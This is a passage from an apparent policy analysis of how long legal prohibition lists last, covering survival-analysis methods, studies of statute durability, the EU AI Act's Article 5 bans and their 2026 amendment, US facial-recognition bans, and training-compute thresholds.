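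Drafters can also change the level of detail over time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators of the most capable AI systems begin with broad principles, supervise closely how companies apply them, and write more specific rules as they learn which safety measures work. This assumes that developers can cope with uncertainty and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can prescribe them. Canada, Britain and other countries with strong regulators could try this more easily than the United States, where companies can go to court and judges now interpret general statutes without deferring to the regulator.

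## How to estimate a listed ban's lifetime

Choosing between a list and more general wording requires estimating how long the list would last. The obvious method is to measure how long past bans lasted. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, did this in *The Futility of Prohibition* (The Technium, 2006) and found about 40 large-scale prohibitions in 1,000 years. He counted only official bans on a specific technology by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture. The longest were old bans, on exploration ships in Ming China (three centuries), silk reeling in Italy (two centuries) and guns in Japan under the shoguns (one century).

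Kelly concluded that bans last little longer than the normal life cycle of a technology, and that they have become shorter as technology has sped up. His figures measure the time from the start of a ban to its end, so they don't show when the ban stopped working. By this measure, the scanner ban would count as having succeeded for 33 years. Kelly acknowledged that it is much harder to tell whether bans worked while they lasted.

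### Why recent bans look short

The main evidence that bans are getting shorter is a chart of how long each one lasted against the year it began. The chart includes only bans that had ended by 2006, so a ban from 1606 could appear with any duration up to 400 years, but a ban from 1996 could appear only if it had lasted ten years or less. The points therefore have to slope downwards at the recent end, whether or not bans are really getting shorter.

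An invented example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that governments adopted four bans in each of three years, and that the four always lasted 10, 40, 90 and 180 years. A chart drawn in 2006 would show this:

| Year the bans began | Durations on the chart | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 10, 40, 90, 180 | 80 |
| 1906 | 10, 40, 90 | 47 |
| 1986 | 10 | 10 |

The average falls from 80 years to 10 even though nothing about the bans has changed. Gaps in old records probably make the fall larger, because a medieval ban that a ruler dropped after two years is less likely to appear in surviving records than one that lasted a century.

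The same mistake made rap look like a deadly career. In March 2015 a graph of musicians' ages at death spread on social media. According to Calling Bullshit, a teaching site about misleading statistics, the graph seemed to show that blues, jazz and gospel were fairly safe, while punk, metal and especially hip-hop were extremely dangerous. The underlying study also found that murder accounted for 51 percent of deaths among rap musicians, against 6 percent across all genres. But as Marginal Revolution's *How a genre of music affects life expectancy of famous musicians* (2015) pointed out, most rap musicians are still alive. In a genre only a few decades old, those who have died necessarily died young, and because young people seldom die of heart disease, murder makes up a larger share of their deaths.

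Kelly may still be right that bans are getting shorter, but a chart of finished bans can't show it. A fair test would compare the share of bans begun in each period that lasted at least ten years, including bans still in force. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research and the American ban on prerecorded calls were both still in force after at least 14 years when Kelly wrote, so the chart would have left them out even if they had met Kelly's definition.

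### Which bans people study

Including bans that have not yet become obsolete helps only if researchers can find them. Britain's cloning ban is easy to find because it produced three rounds of litigation, an emergency statute and a long academic debate. Few people write about a listed ban that everyone understands and obeys. A collection based on court reports and law journals will therefore contain too many failures and underestimate the average lifetime of a ban. The cases from telecommunications, biotechnology, export control and data protection have this bias too.

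The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has been looking for overlooked successes. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies that many at the time considered inevitable. In a forum comment, Maas reported a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases, four times as many as Kelly's. The two counts are not directly comparable, because Maas includes technologies that people gave up without any ban, and many of his cases still need checking. But the gap suggests that the count depends heavily on what the collector is looking for.

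A forecaster can also overestimate how long laws last by remembering mainly famous old ones. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that people think government programmes are immortal because they look at the ones that lasted, such as Social Security, and do not see the boring ones that disappeared. Adding a few years to an estimate to correct for selection is therefore risky, because the direction of the error depends on how the forecaster found the cases.

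### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Medical researchers also face censored cases, because a trial often ends while some patients are still alive. Their methods are called *survival analysis*, or *event history analysis* in the social sciences. *Event History Methods* (Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey, 2010) lists the fall of governments and the outbreak of military disputes among the political events studied this way, and *Using Event History Analysis in Historical Research* (McCammon, 1998) applies the methods to the passage of laws protecting women workers.

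The simplest tool is an estimate that the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), for every failure age tᵢ up to t

S(t) is the estimated probability that an entry is still free of misfits at age t. Each tᵢ is an age at which at least one entry failed, dᵢ is the number of entries that failed at that age, and nᵢ is the number still under observation and free of misfits just before it. For entries that got that far, dᵢ/nᵢ estimates the risk of failing at that age, and 1 − dᵢ/nᵢ estimates the chance of getting past it. The symbol ∏ means that these chances are multiplied together. A censored entry counts in n up to its present age, then drops out without counting as a failure.

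Six cases illustrate the calculation. Four have a documented misfit: the EU rule on calling machines and fax, which omitted e-mail, after 2.6 years; the British ban on replacing an embryo's nucleus, after 11.0; the American autodialer definition, after 11.5; and the EU's list of sensitive data, which omitted genetic data, after 16.3. The other two are censored, meaning that no misfit has been documented yet. The American ban on artificial voices is almost 35 years old, and the video privacy law's wording on "similar audio visual materials" is 38 years old.

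| Age in years | What failed | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | EU calling machines and fax | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 11.0 | UK cloning ban | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.67 |
| 11.5 | US autodialer definition | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.50 |
| 16.3 | EU sensitive data | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.33 |

The median lifetime is the age at which S(t) first falls to one half or below, which here is 11.5 years. Without the two censored cases, S(t) steps down through 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and 0, and the median is 11.0 years. The curves differ much more than the medians. Without the censored cases, the estimated chance of lasting more than 12 years is one in four, and no entry lasts beyond 16.3 years. With them, that chance is one in two, and an estimated third of entries last beyond 16.3 years. Someone planning a ban that has to work for 20 years would draw opposite conclusions from the two curves.

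Both censored cases here are older than all the failures, so counting survivors and dividing by six gives the same figures. The formula is useful when a case is still young. Suppose a seventh entry is 12 years old and has no misfit. It counts in n for the first three failures but not for the fourth, so S(16.3) becomes 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 2/3, or 0.38. Ignoring the young entry would give 0.33, and assuming it will reach 16.3 years would give 0.43.

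The calculation assumes that censored entries would have failed at the same rate as the others. That assumption is doubtful if legislators tend to repeal lists they expect to fail. Parliament repealed its emergency cloning Act of 2001 before any misfit appeared, because it had a broader law ready. If many repeals are like this, treating them as ordinary censored cases will make lists look more durable than they are.

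The dates must also all mark the same kind of event. Dating the sensitive data list's failure by its correction in 2016 would move it from 16.3 years to 20.5, because the later date includes the time legislators took to act. The estimate also depends on what counts as failure. The EU's fax rule and sensitive data list both failed because of what they left out, while their original entries kept working. If only failed entries count, two of the six cases have failed, and the estimated chance of a ban lasting more than 12 years rises from one half to two thirds.

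Six hand-picked cases can illustrate the method, but they can't be used to measure a rate. Even if they were a random sample, the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.20 where S(t) is 0.50, so a 95 percent interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.9.

### The same estimate on more cases

The tables of misfits for telecommunications, biotechnology, export control and data protection contain 34 entries in all. Six of their misfits are marked as disputed, such as the ruling that a text message is not a "telephone call". One can count these as failures, or treat the six entries as still working and therefore censored at their present age. The medians, in years, are:

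| Field | Entries | Disputed misfits count | Disputed misfits do not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 34 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| Export control | 8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| The other three | 26 | 17.3 | 31.8 |

The overall median lifetime is not typical of any field. It falls between the export limits, half of which had failed within a year and a half, and the other entries, most of which lasted more than a decade. Adding a few more chip rules to the collection would lower the median without any change in how long lists last.

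Outside export control, the estimated median lifetime depends on a few judgments about what counts as a misfit. It nearly doubles if the disputed cases are not counted as misfits. If one also disregards the 2001 High Court ruling on cloned embryos, which the Court of Appeal reversed two months later, the survival curve never falls to one half, so there is no median. The entries are also not independent, since three of the eight export cases come from successive versions of the same chip controls. The table is most useful as a reason not to quote a single lifetime for all listed bans.

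### Studies of whole statutes

Political scientists have worked with much larger samples, though they study how long whole laws and programmes last before being amended or ended. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that politics at the time of enactment affects how soon Congress amends significant American laws. Laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones, which could write what they wanted and protect it. Their later project again found that laws are amended sooner if they passed under divided government, when different parties control the presidency and Congress.

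Jordan Ragusa reached a partly different result after tracking when Congress repealed any provision of landmark American laws enacted from 1951 to 2006 (LegBranch, *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, 2010). The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after enactment and then fell steadily. Laws passed under divided government were more durable, but this difference appeared only over a long enough observation period. Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, reconcile the two findings by suggesting that a unified government's laws are safer in their first few years and more at risk later.

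Federal domestic programmes set up between 1971 and 2003 had a four to five percent chance of being changed or ended in each of their first ten years, according to Patashnik's Niskanen Center summary of research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. At that rate, 60 to 66 percent of programmes would last ten years unchanged. Brenner and Fazekas note that Berry and colleagues traced the risk more to shifts in partisan ideology than to how much power a government has. *EU law revisions and legislative drift* (Borghetto and Mäder, 2014) examined 158 major EU acts from 1958 to 2003 and likewise found that major revisions were more likely once decision-makers' preferences had changed.

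Brenner and Fazekas have the largest sample, 2,660 laws enacted in France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2012. Legislators had modified 591 of them by the end of 2012. The other 78 percent were censored, meaning that they had not yet been modified when the observation period ended. The risk of a first modification was highest in the first 20 to 30 months, and it was more than twice as high in the United Kingdom as in the other countries. Laws with an impact assessment, an official study of their likely effects, were modified at a rate 32 to 42 percent lower than laws without one. Brenner and Fazekas do not claim that the assessments caused the difference, since governments did not choose at random which laws to assess.

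Their data do not quite justify their suggestion that European laws stabilize sooner than American ones, after about 30 months rather than ten years. They followed no law for more than seven years, so they could not have seen a second rise in risk around the tenth year. They also counted any modification, while Ragusa counted repealed provisions, and legislators can revise a new law's wording long before they are ready to repeal part of it.

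All these studies agree that the risk changes with age. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) offers one explanation, based on a model of how politicians close government agencies. In the model, closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have learned how well it performs. The risk of closure is low at first, rises as evidence accumulates, and falls once the weak agencies are gone. The economist Anthony Downs had earlier held that an agency becomes safer with every year it survives. If lists follow the pattern in the model, two uneventful years after enactment are weak evidence that a list will last.

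### Why amendment is a poor proxy

These figures are unreliable estimates of obsolescence. Amendments are easier to date than the point at which a law's wording stops fitting the technology, but legislators amend laws for many reasons unrelated to that fit. In the study by Brenner and Fazekas, longer laws were modified sooner, and modifications became less frequent when the economy was growing. Neither pattern has much to do with technology. Amendments can also leave outdated wording in place. In December 2012 Congress passed an amendment to the video privacy law that dealt with online consent but kept the reference to cassettes.

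Counting repeals can make a law look shorter-lived than it was, as Ragusa's own forecast shows. In August 2010 Ragusa estimated a 52 percent chance that the next Congress would repeal at least one provision of that year's health care law if Republicans won only the House, which they did. Ragusa's post mentioned a minor rule on tax forms as a candidate, and Congress repealed it in April 2011. By this measure the law lasted 13 months, although its main provisions survived. Ragusa had warned that the estimate was high mainly because the law was so long, with perhaps 1,300 separate provisions.

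The more bans a list contains, the sooner one of them is likely to fail. If each entry has a two percent chance of failing in any year, independently of the others, half the entries will last more than 34 years. But in a list of ten such entries, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 18 percent, and the median time to the first failure is only 3.4 years. Converting an estimate for whole statutes into one for single entries, or the reverse, therefore requires adjusting for the number of provisions.

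Counting amendments also misses many real failures. Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, observes that political polarisation has made some of the most important American statutes, including the Sherman Antitrust Act, almost impossible to amend. Congress has not changed the autodialer definition since 1991, so a researcher who counted amendments would record it as a complete success. Courts and regulators can also change what a law does without changing its text. Maltzman, Mark and colleagues (2022), in *Stepping on Congress*, had to study separately which major laws the courts take up, because interpretation so often decides what a law does after enactment.

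### What a proper dataset would need

A better estimate would start with every listed ban that a legislature adopted in a given period, taken from the statute book before checking which had failed. Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead have built a dataset of major American repeals from 1877 to 2012, described in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), so a record that long is possible. But repeals are much easier to find than bans that no longer fit the technology they were written for.

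Researchers would then have to track the entries and the list separately. For each entry, they would need the original wording, the kind of entry, the dates of enactment, first misfit, correction and repeal, and the date someone last checked for a misfit. They would also need the date people could first do what the entry forbids, because a ban faces no real test before then, as with the 14-day limit in its first 25 years. Whoever classifies the wording should not know how the entry fared, because a definition is easy to call narrow after it has failed. A second person should date the misfits independently, and researchers should record where the two disagree.

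Unequal scrutiny is harder to deal with, since exporters look for faults in chip rules much more eagerly than websites look for them in privacy laws. The dataset would need a measure of scrutiny, such as the number of lawsuits and official reviews, so that lists nobody checks aren't mistaken for lists that work.

To estimate the share of entries that survive ten years, with a margin of error of ten percentage points at 95 percent confidence, researchers would need about 100 independent entries, each at least ten years old or already failed. To compare entries that name techniques, thresholds, data types and uses, they would need about 100 of each. They would need more in practice because entries in the same statute share drafters, regulators and critics and tend to fail together.

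## How AI prohibition lists have fared so far

Few AI bans are old enough to plot a survival curve for them. The oldest discussed here is San Francisco's ban on facial recognition, from May 2019. The most important, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, has applied only since February 2025. Legislators have already amended both, San Francisco's after seven months and Article 5 after about two years.

### Article 5, from draft to law

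The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 would have banned four AI practices. The AI Act that the EU adopted on 13 June 2024 bans eight, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

| Practice | Proposal of 2021 | Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Subliminal techniques only | Also deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques |
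| Exploiting vulnerable people | Age or disability | Also a person's social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | By public authorities | By anyone |
| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Banned, with exceptions | Banned, with exceptions |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Not listed | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
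| Building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping | Not listed | Banned |
| Recognising emotions at work or in education | Not listed | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as religion | Not listed | Banned |

García Majado (2025), in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, attributes most of this growth to the European Parliament. The Council proposed changes to the existing bans but no new ones. Parliament also failed to secure several restrictions it wanted. It sought to ban anyone from using live biometric identification in public places, to restrict searches of recorded footage, and to ban emotion recognition in policing and migration. Its proposed ban on crime prediction covered predictions about groups as well as individuals, including those based on a person's location or criminal record.

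Some of these limits are hard to reconcile with the Act's own reasons. The preamble justifies the ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools by the technology's unreliability and the imbalance of power in those settings. As García Majado points out, the technology is no more reliable at a border, where the imbalance of power is greater. The ban on live identification also covers only its use, so companies may still sell such systems. These objections concern compromises that legislators knowingly made, so they do not show when a mismatch arose between the list and the technology.

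Half of the entries on the EU's final list were missing from the proposal written three years earlier. The list grew because more people had a say in it, and new technology explains little of the growth. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from pictures on the internet, had been in the news since January 2020. The EU's data protection authorities asked for several of the added bans in June 2021, two months after the proposal and well before ChatGPT.

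Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The bans applied from 2 February 2025, earlier than most of the Act. Two days later the Commission published guidelines on how it interprets them, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as non-binding. The rules on enforcing the bans did not apply until 2 August 2026, so for a year and a half there was no working system of supervision, although people could already invoke the bans in civil cases.

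### Why Article 5 is harder to change than Annex III

The AI Act has a second list, in Annex III, of "high-risk" uses in eight areas, such as employment and border control. These uses are legal, but developers must meet extra requirements. The Commission can add, change or remove a use by delegated amendment. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas and be at least as risky as those already listed. Parliament or the Council can block an amendment within three months, and either can extend that period to six. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

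Article 5 has no such procedure. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) confirms that only new legislation can change it. The difference comes from the EU's treaties, which let legislators delegate only the "non-essential" elements of a law. A decision to ban a practice, with fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, is hard to call non-essential.

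Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether to amend the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 or the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, and to report to Parliament and the Council. Most EU review clauses allow three to five years before the first evaluation, so this one is unusually demanding. The Commission can still conclude that nothing needs to change.

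### The first annual review

The Commission published its first assessment on 20 May 2026, but most of the evidence dated from before August 2025. It had consulted the member states, invited public comments and searched a database of AI incidents.

At a meeting in May 2025, most member states saw no need to amend Article 5, and nine confirmed this in writing. They reasoned that the bans had applied for only three months, nobody was enforcing them, and there were hardly any cases to learn from. One country suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other EU laws probably covered the risk but promised to keep watching it.

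The public consultation drew 547 responses, slightly more than 10 percent of which proposed additional bans. The remaining respondents were not necessarily content with the list. The consultation was mainly about high-risk systems, and respondents who skipped the question were counted as considering the list sufficient, according to a footnote in the European Commission report.

The incident search was more informative. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI incidents, which software compiles mainly from news reports. It held 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. The Commission looked more closely at about 30 percent of all the incidents, and roughly two thirds of those, about 750, involved practices that Article 5 banned or might have to ban. These figures are rough,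 since the database covers the whole world and its summaries are often too short to classify an incident.

The Commission considered a new ban justified only if a harmful practice fell outside Article 5 and other EU laws did not deal with it adequately. It found one potential gap, in AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people did not cover these systems, because the victims may never have used them and are not manipulated into doing anything.

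The Commission plans to monitor other problems, including financial fraud, addictive design, emotion recognition in migration, and chatbots that offer companionship or mental health support. A system built for financial fraud may fall under the manipulation ban, but only if it causes "significant" harm, and nobody yet knows how national authorities will interpret that word.

### The two new bans

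Legislators were already closing this gap when the Commission reported it. On 19 November 2025, the Commission had proposed the amendments that became Regulation 2026/1744. The regulation's main purpose was to postpone the high-risk rules, but it also let developers use sensitive data to test for bias. Michael McNamara, who led the negotiations for Parliament, told Irish Legal News that he had made sure the bill dealt with sexual deepfakes (*EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*).

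Pressure to act increased in late December 2025 and January 2026, when users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, and posted them on the social network X.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* regulation (2026) adds two entries to Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, videos or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, with an exception for conduct that national law permits, such as police work and safety testing.

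The difficult cases are general image generators, which can produce almost anything. A company breaks the new rules if it offers a system intended to make the banned material. It also breaks them if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes, and the company has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. Users break the rules only if they set out to make the material. Retouching the background of an existing intimate picture does not count as making it.

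Both entries name an output and leave open how a system produces it. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. Companies' obligations can therefore change with the technology without a change to the text, but companies will be less certain whether they have done enough.

The EU adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The new bans have applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). By the dating rules used for other lists, the time to first misfit was 1.9 years, from the Act's adoption to the Commission's report. The correction lag, counted from that report, was 49 days until the regulation was adopted and a little over six months until companies had to comply.

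That lag is misleadingly short. The incidents in the Commission's search ended in May 2025, so officials could have documented the gap about a year earlier. The amendment was also part of a bill with a deadline of 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules would otherwise have started. The regulation entered into force six days before that. It took less than eight months from proposal to adoption, compared with an average of 17 months for EU laws adopted at first reading. A gap found when no urgent bill is available will probably take longer to close.

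### Obsolescence or omission?

According to the regulation's preamble, Article 5 needed amending because of technological and social developments "since the adoption" of the Act, including the widespread use of systems that generate such images. McNamara similarly said that the law had "struggled to keep pace". If these accounts are right, the list became obsolete in less than two years.

AI tools for making fake nudes existed years before the EU agreed on the AI Act. In June 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, and withdrew it within days after an outcry. In September 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, police in the Spanish town of Almendralejo were investigating boys who had made such images of more than 20 girls. The next month the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported finding about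 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum for child abuse material. It judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal.

The legislators certainly knew about the problem. On 14 May 2024, a month before they signed the AI Act, they adopted a directive on violence against women that requires member states to criminalise the sharing of intimate deepfakes made without consent. The AI Act itself requires people to label deepfakes, but the EU chose not to ban the tools for making them.

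This is best classified as a missing entry, and the gap was already visible in 2024. Whether it was a drafting failure or a policy choice depends on whether one thinks criminal law could have been enough. The scale of the problem did change, because by 2026 people could make these images with a popular chatbot instead of seeking out an obscure app. That probably explains why legislators acted when they did, but they could have written the same entry two years earlier.

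None of the eight original bans has an official misfit so far. This is little evidence of their quality, because the enforcement rules had applied for only four months by early December 2026. Companies could break Article 5 from the start, whereas researchers could not at first break the 14-day limit on embryo research, but hardly anyone was in a position to record a failure of the Article 5 bans.

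### Facial recognition bans in the United States

American bans on facial recognition are older, and several have already changed or ended.

| Place | Ban adopted | What happened | When | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, city departments | May 2019 | Amended to allow ordinary phones | December 2019 | 0.6 |
| California, police body cameras | October 2019 | Expired | January 2023 | 3.2 |
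| Vermont, police | October 2020 | Exception for child sexual exploitation cases | 2021 | Less than 1 |
| New Orleans, police | December 2020 | Use allowed for violent crime | July 2022 | 1.6 |
| Virginia, local police | April 2021 | Replaced by a list of permitted uses | July 2022 | 1.2 |

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted on 14 May 2019 to forbid city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology. The supervisors wanted to stop police surveillance, but the ban also covered the iPhones the city had issued to employees, which unlock by recognising the owner's face. Keeping such a phone broke the rule even with the feature switched off. On 17 December 2019 the supervisors amended the ordinance. Departments may now have a product that includes facial recognition if they need its other functions and have no suitable alternative, but employees still may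 not use the face recognition and must type a passcode.

The ban was too broad from its first day. Apple had introduced the feature in November 2017, a year and a half before the vote, so the fault was in the ban's design. It was easy to correct because the same small body that passed the ordinance could amend it, and nobody wanted to take away the phones. Portland, Oregon, banned facial recognition in September 2020, both for the city and for private businesses in public places, but exempted people unlocking their own or their employer's devices.

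San Francisco's ban has been less successful at stopping police facial recognition searches. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that the city's police had asked other agencies to run at least five searches since the ban, none of which found a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, received results from at least 13 such searches. In Salvador's terms, people were obeying the rule less. San Francisco's ordinance also bars the use of information obtained through facial recognition, so its wording was not obviously at fault.

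From 1 July 2021, Virginia prohibited local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless a state law expressly authorised it. The legislature passed such a law the following year, and police could use the technology again from 1 July 2022. The new law lists permitted purposes, such as identifying a suspect or a body, and forbids live tracking of people in public. Police may use only software that has scored at least 98 percent across all demographic groups in a federal accuracy test.

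This was a reversal of policy, not a failure of the ban's wording. The ban arguably did what its text suggested, by stopping the police from adopting the technology until the legislature had voted on it. Ohm defends technology-specific surveillance laws for this reason. New Orleans also reversed its policy after a rise in violent crime. California's ban on facial recognition in body cameras had a three-year expiry clause, and the legislature let it lapse.

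Of the five bans in the table, only San Francisco's has a clear misfit. All five were amended or repealed within about three years, but mostly for political reasons, so those changes are a poor measure of obsolescence. The table also leaves out the bans that survived. Boston's, adopted in June 2020, and Portland's both appear to still be in force.

### Texas and other countries

Texas has the broadest list of AI bans of any American state. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act became law on 22 June 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans developing or deploying an AI system with intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, or to infringe constitutional rights. State and local government may not use AI for social scoring, or to identify people from biometric data collected online without their consent if this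 would violate their rights. The Act also bans systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes, a year before the EU added these to its own list.

Most of the Texan entries depend on the developer's intent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU's ban on manipulation applies even without intent to manipulate. An entry based on intent is unlikely to ban harmless products, and it still applies if a company adopts a new technique, but it may cover very little. The Texan entry on sexual material covers only systems made with the "sole intent" of producing it, so it excludes general image generators with poor safeguards, which the EU tried to cover in 2026.

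Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and only after giving a company 60 days to fix the alleged violation. No court or agency appears to have documented a misfit in the Act's first 11 months, but this is weak evidence that the list fits, since only one office can bring a case.

Outside the EU, national AI laws differ in whether they ban particular practices. Japan's law of May 2025 and South Korea's, in force since January 2026, do not. Kazakhstan's, signed in November 2025, closely follows Article 5 of the EU AI Act, with entries on manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition without consent. It also has a general ban on producing content that other Kazakh laws prohibit. Vietnam's law of December 2025 has more broadly worded bans, such as one on using simulated people or events to deceive the public and cause serious harm.

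In December 2024, Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill that bans, among other practices, systems that create or spread child sexual abuse material. The EU had adopted its list six months earlier without such an entry, which is further evidence that noticing the omission did not take unusual foresight.

### Training-compute thresholds

Some AI laws set a threshold for the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model, much like the short-lived computer and chip limits in export control law. A company may train a model of any size, but above the threshold it has extra duties, such as publishing safety documents or reporting incidents.

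President Biden set the first prominent training-compute threshold on 30 October 2023, in an executive order that required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). No publicly known model had reached that level, so the threshold was meant for the next generation. President Trump revoked the order 1.2 years later for political reasons. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, uses the same threshold to define a "frontier model", and New York's RAISE Act and the decree that implements South Korea's AI law also use it. The EU set its threshold ten times lower and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk".

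On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed how much computation it uses. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the company's chief science officer on how to measure AI progress.

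backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. California's definition also counts later stages of training, so a difference in accounting does not explain why the company's models fell below the threshold. A commenter there added that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded the figure.

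California's threshold therefore still covers some models, but misses others that are among the most capable in the world. A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer under the law. But for its models below the threshold, it has none of the duties that apply to each new frontier model, such as publishing a report on the model's capabilities and risks.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said the threshold had already left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

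Companies usually ask for higher limits, as computer manufacturers did in the 1990s, so a request for a lower one deserves some weight. McCandlish said a lower limit would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That belief is flattering to Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check it because other laboratories keep their figures secret.

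The request also shows that these thresholds can need lowering over time, whereas officials kept raising the export limits on computers. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise a training threshold too, because more developers can afford to cross it. But better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. If both happen at once, a single threshold can cover mediocre models from inefficient developers while missing excellent ones from efficient developers, and changing the number can't fix both errors.

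Anthropic's statement came 1.2 years after SB 53 became law and 3.1 years after the number first appeared in the executive order. It does not count as a documented misfit because it came from a company. An official finding may follow soon, since SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The legislature would have to pass a law to change the number. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold itself by delegated amendment.

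## How to forecast the life of an AI prohibition list

Article 5 of the AI Act contains no computing threshold. Its few numbers are legal ones. For example, police may use live facial recognition to find a suspect only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Faster chips cannot make such numbers obsolete, so the short-lived export limits are a poor guide to how long Article 5 will last. The 26 entries from telecommunications, biotechnology and data protection are a better guide.

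### Sorting the ten entries

*Prohibited AI practices* contains the wording of the eight original bans, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the wording of the two bans on sexual material. For each ban, the table below lists the words that new technology or business practices could most easily undermine, and the older rule that the ban most resembles.

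The yearly chances of a first misfit are judgements. The 26 older entries had a median time to first misfit of 17.3 years, which implies a steady risk of about 4 percent a year, or about 2 percent if disputed misfits do not count. AI is changing faster than telephones did, and the Commission has to look for gaps every year, so the chances for Article 5 average 5 percent. An entry gets 8 percent if people can avoid it by getting the same result another way, 2 percent if it names that result, and 5 percent if it falls in between.

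The last column gives a range of years after adoption. The first official misfit has a 50% chance of falling within that range, a 25% chance of coming earlier, and a 25% chance of coming later. For the safest entries, the table gives only the lower end, because the upper end is about 70 years, too far off to be meaningful.

| Entry | Kind | Most exposed words | Closest precedent and its time to first misfit | Yearly chance | Range in years |
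|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Use | "purposefully", "significant harm" | US drug analogue law, "substantially similar": about 6 years | 5% | 8–30 |
| Exploiting vulnerable people | Use, with a closed list of groups | "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" | EU list of sensitive data: 16.3 | 5% | 8–30 |
| Intimate images without consent | Use | "realistic", "identifiable" | US ban on artificial voices: none in almost 35 | 2% | 15 or more |
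| Child sexual abuse material | Use | Definition borrowed from a 2011 directive | US ban on artificial voices: none in almost 35 | 2% | 15 or more |
| Social scoring | Use | "social score", "unrelated" contexts | "Telephone solicitation": none in almost 35 | 2% | 17 or more |
| Predicting crime | Use, limited by technique | "based solely on" | AI chip rule with two thresholds: 1.0 | 8% | 6–19 |
| Facial recognition databases | Technique | "untargeted scraping" | US autodialer definition: 11.5 | 8% | 6–19 |
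| Recognising emotions | Use, limited by place | "infer emotions", "workplace" | US wiretap law, "aural acquisition": 17.3 | 8% | 6–19 |
| Sorting people by biometric data | Use, limited by data type | "biometric data", closed list of traits | EU list of sensitive data: 16.3 | 5% | 8–30 |
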